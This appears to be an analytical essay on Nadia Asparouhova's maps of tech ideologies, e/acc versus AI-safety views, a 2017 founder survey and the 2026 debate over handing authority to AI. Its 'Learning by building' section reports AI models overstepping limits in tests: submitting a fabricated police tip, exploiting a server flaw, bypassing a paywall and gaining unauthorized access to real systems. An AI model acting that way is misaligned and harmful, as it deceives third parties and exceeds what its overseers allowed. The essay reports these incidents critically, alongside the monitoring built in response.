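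Preventing a disaster also involves a lot of building. Collier, who calls many effective altruists "temporarily embarrassed techno-optimists," gives examples from AI that include better safety tests and methods for getting useful work out of potentially dangerous systems. In biology, people are developing security protocols for DNA synthesis machines, virus detectors for wastewater and germ-killing ultraviolet light.

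Crawford belongs to the movement Asparouhova seems to like best, and he calls reducing risk "a crucial aspect of progress." He compares METR, an organization that tests AI models, to Underwriters Laboratories, whose engineers spent years around 1900 developing safety tests for electrical parts and building materials, and so made fires much rarer. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) similarly asks how people can get the benefits of science while providing enough safety to flourish.

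Asparouhova has a point about where warnings can lead. Crawford fears that talk of steering technology easily turns into calls to halt it, and that effective altruists could become Luddites in practice while remaining optimists at heart. Collier cites the antinuclear movement of the 1970s. People had good reasons to fear nuclear weapons, and the fear helped produce rules on nuclear power that Collier considers a terrible mistake. As she says, someone who draws attention to a real risk can't easily control how strongly others respond.

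Asparouhova's own remedy is worse. She says technologists owe the public a hopeful picture of the future, especially when they are privately terrified. But an engineer who is terrified that a dam will burst should warn the town. Her advice also undermines her argument that citizens should hear from two informed camps and then decide, because citizens can't weigh a fear that experts hide from them. She does add that leaders shouldn't be "pollyannaish," and a milder version of her advice would be fine, such as describing a danger honestly and then explaining what people can do about it.

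### Learning by building

Asparouhova reports that e/accs think people will understand AI's risks only "by actually trying things, instead of designing safety protocols in a vacuum." By the end of 2026, there was a fair amount of evidence about how this approach works in practice.

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up tasks and perform them on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the site gave no description, and submitted the form. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms in general.

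The tip went to a spam folder, and Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that nobody at Anthropic noticed until September 28. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families."

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around a paywall to reach data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) adds that Claude models filed visa forms and that the White House now requires disclosure.

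There had been worse incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and that OpenAI had made a disclosure of its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told Claude it was in an offline simulation, although a setup error had connected it to the internet. When researchers later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. But Anthropic also found that the models never strayed from their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide the evidence.

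Much of this supports the e/accs. A committee drafting safety rules in 2022 would not have thought of the murder tip. Anthropic's staff tried to list the forbidden actions in advance, and they missed one. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic built after the cybersecurity incidents. It blocks a model's action when the model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly has internet access. Anthropic researchers say their case studies of misbehaving models provide "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models," which is roughly what Asparouhova says e/accs believe.

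But Anthropic learned from trying things only because people went back and checked. Staff first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a January incident in which the company's model had got into a stranger's computer system. They didn't discover it until August, even though the company employs many people to worry about such incidents. They then searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious.

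Learning from mistakes works if the mistakes are small and somebody spots them in time. It helped a great deal that Claude hid nothing, since the safety camp worries most about a system that would hide things. What Anthropic learned by building also led it to slow down. After the murder tip, it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

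OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the model's planned October release, and that its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. An e/acc could correctly point out that OpenAI had to build the model to find this out, but the tests could stop the release only because OpenAI had standards to hold the model to. The e/accs are right that safety researchers need real systems to study, but that doesn't mean companies should release those systems or build the next ones faster.

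Leaders of the labs had also begun to publicly support slowing AI development. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety.

The people with the most experience building AI favored going slower, which is awkward for e/acc. But Asparouhova's suspicion about strategy applies here too, because a company that is ahead has less to lose from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. Her suspicion fits the shelved model less well, since OpenAI had paid to build it and gave up a planned release.

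### The frightened public

Asparouhova has a separate label, "indefinite pessimism," for ordinary people who fear technology. She says they are afraid of the future and "reflexively lobby against it" but cannot explain why it will be bad. She finds this understandable because most people experience technology as a mysterious force with power over their lives.

She's right that many people are afraid. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. But people could explain their fears. When Pew asked those who rated AI's risks as high to give reasons in their own words, the most common worry was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. The voters who rejected data centers in 2026 had also heard a lot about the cost of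 living, which is a specific complaint even if they were wrong about data centers.

Asparouhova also warned that if technologists "project doom," others will take their cue from them. Religion News Service reports that in April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on the chat server of the activist group PauseAI, which condemned the attack and all other violence. According to Transformer, some of the anti-AI public celebrated, while AI safety insiders were appalled. One attack is weak evidence about a movement, but people who warn that a company may kill everyone need to make it very clear that they oppose violence against it.

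By August 2025 Asparouhova was finding more fault with her own side. In her newsletter, *Monomythical*, she complained that when the public fears social media or AI, people in tech often react by "doubling down on their ingroup" instead of engaging with the concern. She recommended the example of three biotech founders who had won people over to unsettling ideas such as embryo selection by being relatable, concrete and credible. Aging researchers, for instance, stopped talking about immortality and started talking about "extending healthy lifespan."

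This is hard to reconcile with her earlier enthusiasm for a movement that calls its critics "decels." As early as 2023, the musician Grimes warned e/acc's founders, "You are freaking people out," and said they were causing people to agitate for regulation. Asparouhova quoted this in The New Atlantis but then defended the founders.

Her new advice is better, though it relies heavily on tone. Loyal, one of the companies she holds up as an example, is developing drugs to help dogs live longer. It chose from the start to seek approval from the Food and Drug Administration, a process it describes as rigorous, expensive and "exactly as it should be." A regulator checks that the drugs are safe, so dog owners don't have to take Loyal's word for it. The equivalent for AI would be an agency that had to approve new models before release, and even Crawford, who wants thorough testing, opposes that.

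## Which camps does she see in tech, and does her map hold up?

Asparouhova sees accelerationists and AI safety people as only a small part of tech. She has mapped the industry's factions three times since 2023 and found more each time, and her latest map leaves out e/acc.

### From two elites to seven movements

In Tablet Magazine's *Silicon Valley’s Civil War* (2023), she describes a fight between two groups of very rich people. She calls the older group the Davos elite, after the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum meets. It includes finance executives, management consultants, nonprofit leaders and early tech founders such as Bill Gates and eBay's Pierre Omidyar. They got rich while trade and the internet were connecting countries, they think of themselves as citizens of the world, and they approach social problems the way a consultant approaches a client's supply chain. Their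 opponents are a newer group around Andreessen, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, who care more about talent than credentials and prefer bypassing institutions to working through them.

Asparouhova says the divide isn't simply between liberals and conservatives, and she points to Garry Tan, who criticizes San Francisco's progressives but expects to remain a Democrat. But her other examples make it look largely partisan. Omidyar and LinkedIn's Reid Hoffman pledged $27 million to make AI serve fairness and justice, while Andreessen complained about training AI on the "woke mind virus." Salesforce tied its executives' pay to environmental and social goals, a practice Andreessen has also attacked. Attitudes to globalization don't separate the two sides cleanly either. Her example of a company resisting government surveillance under the Davos elite is Apple, a highly multinational company that refused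 to build a back door for the FBI.

By early 2024, in The New Atlantis, she had replaced the two elites with several factions, which had reacted differently to the public's turn against tech. Some people felt remorse and began working on misinformation and algorithmic bias. One was Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who appeared in the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Others blamed America's managerial class. They read Nick Land and the blogger Mencius Moldbug, who thinks liberal democracy is turning into a bureaucratic oligarchy and wants to return to monarchy. She says this "neoreactionary" movement grew into the New Right, the populist conservatism whose tech backers supported JD Vance in 2022. The progress and abundance camp thought the country had stopped valuing innovation. A group of San Francisco reformers organized to win school board and district attorney elections.

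This was a better map, because it explained how people who had worked in the same offices could draw opposite lessons from the same events. Asparouhova says these groups all prefer definite plans to vague optimism, but a plan to return to monarchy has little in common with a plan for bike lanes.

The third map came out of a meeting that she and Tim Hwang held with a roomful of funders, writers and academics on the eve of the 2024 election. In *Rewriting the Californian Ideology*, published in American Affairs in May 2025, she lists seven movements. Five had appeared in her New Atlantis essay. The sixth is the network state, the investor Balaji Srinivasan's proposal to found new countries that begin as online communities, which she had written about in 2023. The seventh is American dynamism, which grew up around aerospace, defense and manufacturing companies near Los Angeles. She also gives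 three dimensions on which the movements differ, and places some of the movements along them.

| Movement | Human nature | Preserve or innovate | Relation to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Trust a few visionaries | Innovate | – |
| Abundance | – | Innovate | Reform it |
| New Right | – | Preserve | Reform it |
| American dynamism | Trust a few visionaries | – | – |
| Effective altruism | – | – | Work with it |
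| Tech ethicists | People need restraining | – | Work with it |
| Network state | – | – | – |

More than half of the table is empty, and the network state has no position at all. But Asparouhova says the people in the room disagreed about how to classify the movements, so the table is a record of their discussion, not a finished theory.

She takes the dimension of human nature from the economist Thomas Sowell but changes its meaning. In Sowell's "constrained vision," everyone, including experts, is selfish and ignorant, so society should rely on markets, traditions and laws that nobody designed as a whole. In his "unconstrained vision," wise people can work out better arrangements and should have the power to make them. A tech ethicist who wants experts to redesign social media might well belong on the unconstrained side. E/acc may be the clearest example of the constrained vision in tech,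 since its founders argue that no regulator can know enough to outdo the market.

But e/acc isn't on the list, which is consistent with her remark a few months earlier that it was an umbrella term for several subcultures. EA's inclusion is more surprising, since in 2022 she had said it belonged with the Wall Street elite. She now counts it among tech's own movements, though she calls it "a carryover from the early 2010s." AI barely appears in the essay, except as a subject on which tech leaders openly disagree. That is a serious gap in a map of tech's ideologies from 2025, when AI was the main thing the industry was building.

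### Is tech still libertarian?

The essay's title refers to a 1995 essay by two British media scholars, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron. (Asparouhova's text dates it to 1992, but her footnote has the right year.) They argued that Silicon Valley had combined the counterculture's style with faith in the free market, a combination they called the Californian Ideology. They considered its politics "impeccably libertarian" and said its believers hoped the internet would produce a "Jeffersonian democracy" in which everyone could speak freely online.

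Asparouhova thinks this description is out of date, if it was ever accurate. In her view, people in tech want to free talented individuals for the sake of everyone else, and they want a government that can get things done. She contrasts the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank whose stated aim is a free society, with the Institute for Progress, whose stated aim is faster scientific and industrial progress. Both might want to repeal the same regulation, but for different reasons. The Institute for Progress also works with the National Science Foundation on new ways to fund research, and it wants faster environmental reviews and clinical trials. She therefore calls today's tech "Hamiltonian," after Alexander Hamilton, who wanted a strong national government that would promote industry, whereas Jefferson distrusted central power.

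Jennifer Pahlka's career, which Asparouhova describes in her New Atlantis essay, is good evidence for this. In the Obama years Pahlka founded Code for America, which had software engineers build web applications for cities. By 2023 she wanted a more capable state, arguing that better apps couldn't fix a government that handed its digital projects to contractors and expected them to follow orders.

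Other examples fit less well. Asparouhova opens the essay with the Department of Government Efficiency, Musk's effort to cut the federal government, which is a strange way to introduce people who want to build up the state. Srinivasan's network state fits even less well. She calls his plan "a grand civic experiment" and says it isn't really libertarian, because he wants to build new governments instead of escaping from government. The Ideas Letter's *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley* describes the same plan as an "escape doctrine for digital aristocrats," with citizenship à la carte and police forces paid by use. The insult may be unfair, but libertarians have long dreamed of a world in which small states compete for willing residents, and that dream has nothing to do with strengthening the American government.

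She also calls tech's values "collectivist," a word she borrows from the journalist Gregory Ferenstein. The word is misleading because it usually means putting the group's claims before the individual's. Hardly anyone calls Adam Smith a collectivist, though he also thought that people pursuing their own projects would benefit everyone.

### What tech founders said in 2017

Asparouhova's best evidence is a survey that Ferenstein conducted with two political scientists. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) drew a random sample of founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of tech companies. In the last week of February 2017 they approached 4,245 of them and received 691 responses, a rate of 16 percent. They excluded 88 people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. Most of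 the rest were millionaires. In the same week they surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

In 2016, 75.2 percent of the founders supported Hillary Clinton and 8.8 percent supported Trump. Among the founders, 82 percent favored universal health care even if it meant higher taxes, and 76 percent favored raising taxes on people who earn more than $250,000. But 82 percent also said that firing workers was too hard and that the government should make it easier, and 74 percent wanted labor unions to lose influence.

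This combination was rare. Asked to choose among four combinations of policies, 60.1 percent of the founders wanted the government to tax the wealthy for social programs but not to regulate business tightly, compared with 36.3 percent of Democrats in the general public. Asparouhova says the researchers called this "an entirely new political category." That phrase doesn't appear in the 2018 text, though the researchers do call the mix unique there. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they mentioned another name for such people, "liberaltarian."

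Self-interest doesn't fully explain the founders' dislike of regulation. The researchers asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among the founders, 93 percent thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96 percent thought the florists' was, though presumably few had a financial stake in flower shops. Most Democrats in the public thought the florists were being unfair. Computer science students at Stanford were also more likely than biology students to favor taxing the rich without tightly regulating business, by 57 percent to 39 percent.

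The figures that Asparouhova relies on most are weaker. She reports that 24 percent of tech elites wanted a hands-off government, compared with 44 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans. But the survey asked about a society in which government "does nothing except provide national defense and police protection," which would mean no public schools or government pensions. It is hard to believe that 44 percent of Democrats wanted this, especially since only 3.9 percent of them chose light regulation and no redistribution when they had to pick one of the four combinations. Many people probably agreed because the statement was about being left alone to earn money, which sounded pleasant.

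The founders were more consistent, since 19.3 percent of them chose light regulation and no redistribution. They were less likely than Republicans (27.4 percent) to want this hands-off economic policy, but about five times as likely as ordinary Democrats. Asparouhova's comparison suggests the opposite, that the founders were less libertarian than Democrats. She also omits the Democratic donors, of whom only 5.1 percent agreed with the libertarian statement. Her main conclusion still holds, because more than three quarters of the founders did not endorse the libertarian society.

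A survey from 2017 can show that founders disagreed with Democrats about regulation and labor long before some of them supported Trump in 2024, but not what they thought in 2025, after a pandemic, a crash in startup funding and the arrival of ChatGPT. On some subjects, the old answers suggest a large change. In the survey, 87 percent of the founders supported free trade agreements, 56 percent wanted more immigration, and 44 percent thought trade policy should put the well-being of people abroad ahead of that of Americans. Those views sound like the Davos elite's. If people in tech now dream of "revitalizing domestic production," as Asparouhova says, then either their views have changed or different people are speaking for the industry.

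### Did tech move right?

Asparouhova rejects the common story of a "rightward shift." She argues that tech never fully agreed with the Democrats, even under Obama, so its later break with them doesn't mean its values changed. But a founder who voted for Clinton in 2016 and Trump in 2024 has moved right in the sense most people care about, even if he always thought it was too hard to fire people.

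Several critics think such a move has happened. Schneider (2025) argues in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* that the old ideology came back in 2025. During Trump's first term, tech workers walked out, formed unions and forced their employers to give up contracts for military and surveillance tools. By 2025, companies had dismissed much of their trust and safety staff and were embracing military contracts. Schneider's best evidence comes from Andreessen, a longtime Democratic supporter who backed Trump in 2024 and told an interviewer that "the Californian ideology was real and correct."

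That quotation is awkward for Asparouhova, since Andreessen is a leading figure in both her 2023 map and her account of e/acc. But military contracts fit her description of tech better than the libertarian one, because a company that sells weapons to the Pentagon depends on a strong state. They also show that tech can be both "Hamiltonian" and "right-wing". In *The Rise of the Tech Hamiltonians*, Mead uses almost the same label as Asparouhova for a group he places in Trump's coalition.

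Jacobin's *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Farther and Farther Right* (2026) goes further than Schneider and claims that tech culture as a whole, not just the billionaires, has "shifted decisively." Its opening evidence is a happy hour at a San Francisco bookmaker where left-liberals drank with nationalists and Collier's Asterisk was among the magazines on display. This sounds like the mixed crowd Asparouhova's map would predict, although perhaps the nationalists wouldn't have been welcome ten years earlier.

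She replies to all such critics that the people working with the White House are "only one faction among tech's broader ambitions," and that other factions have openly rejected much of what it does. There is support for this. During the 2024 campaign, The New York Review of Books judged that Trumpism was still a minority tendency among the tech elite, though right-wing ideas had gained a wider audience there. According to the Niskanen Center, Tanner Greer, a writer Asparouhova quotes, thinks tech's leaders want a closer relationship with the state but won't commit to a political party. After a year of Trump's second term, The Argument reported "a sense of embarrassment and a sense of retreat" among some people in tech, while for others populism was the whole point.

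She is probably right that most of tech didn't become Trumpist, but counting factions is a poor way to measure their influence. A faction with Vance as vice president and Musk cutting federal agencies matters more than one that mostly shares evidence of human progress, such as charts of rising literacy. Critics who say that tech moved right are often talking about the people with the most money and power, and they have a strong case about those people.

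Asparouhova warned that tech could fail if it combined distrust of institutions with a stubborn focus on efficiency and individualism, because the American public wouldn't accept that combination. The votes against data centers in 2026 make this look like one of her better predictions.

### Who should decide, people or AI?

In November 2026 AI leaders argued over whether people should hand authority to AI, a question her map ought to help with because it concerns human nature, tradition and government. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that the same reasoning applies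 to other decisions. Mills also cited Dario Amodei's remark that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will want to turn decisions over to AI.

Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea." Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He opposes letting AI govern society but often favors letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug. He also wants humans to supervise AI that helps build the next generation of AI. Axios stood by its report.

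The distinction is sensible, but it blurs when the task is important enough. An AI that allocates a hospital's budget from beginning to end is completing a task and also deciding who gets treated.

Asparouhova's dimension of preserving against innovating doesn't sort these people. Wang and Altman want to preserve human control, but they run companies trying to build the technology that threatens it. Her dimension of relations with the state sorts them hardly any better. She says effective altruists work with the government and think it basically functions, and Amodei's insistence on "legitimate democratic processes" fits that description. But Altman had also asked the UN Security Council for international oversight in September. And Williams (2026) claims in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for handover is mainstream among effective altruists, which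 would be odd if they were satisfied with existing governments.

The dimension of human nature is more promising. If people are too flawed to govern themselves well, it makes some sense to look for a better ruler. But someone with a low opinion of humanity may also doubt that humans can build a ruler worth trusting. People who reach these two conclusions differ in how much they trust the AI, and Asparouhova has no dimension for that. The main example in *Handing over humanity*, by the biotech writer Teslo (2026), is an employee of a big AI lab who expects a benevolent AI to rule everyone. He doesn't want this, but he thinks nobody can stop superintelligence, and he is more afraid that everyone will die than that an AI will rule.

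That helps explain why opponents can accuse Amodei of two apparently opposite things. In September, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that allies of the president were attacking Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism." Two months later, he was denying that he wanted AI to take charge. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could easily both fear it and hope to make it a good ruler, whether or not Amodei does.

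The dispute also cuts across the line between e/accs and doomers. The founders of e/acc say they have no particular loyalty to biological life, and Teslo describes people in San Francisco who would accept human extinction if something better replaced us. Musk, who signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, now expects humans to become "like pet Labradors." Asparouhova had noticed that he supported EA in 2022, Ron DeSantis in 2023 and Trump in 2024, and he may change camps too often for any map to place him.

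Business interests explain part of the argument. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei accusing rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praise human control without building anything different. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Amodei also had commercial reasons to reassure people, since Anthropic had gone public the week before. But some of the opposition to handover is older than this quarrel. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, was attacking the industry's "silent consensus" in October. He said people in the industry accept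 that AI will take over because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it would be good.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the labs know that handover is unpopular but have no better plan. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants "humanists" to lead the opposition because effective altruists are too close to the companies. Asparouhova's seven movements include no such group.
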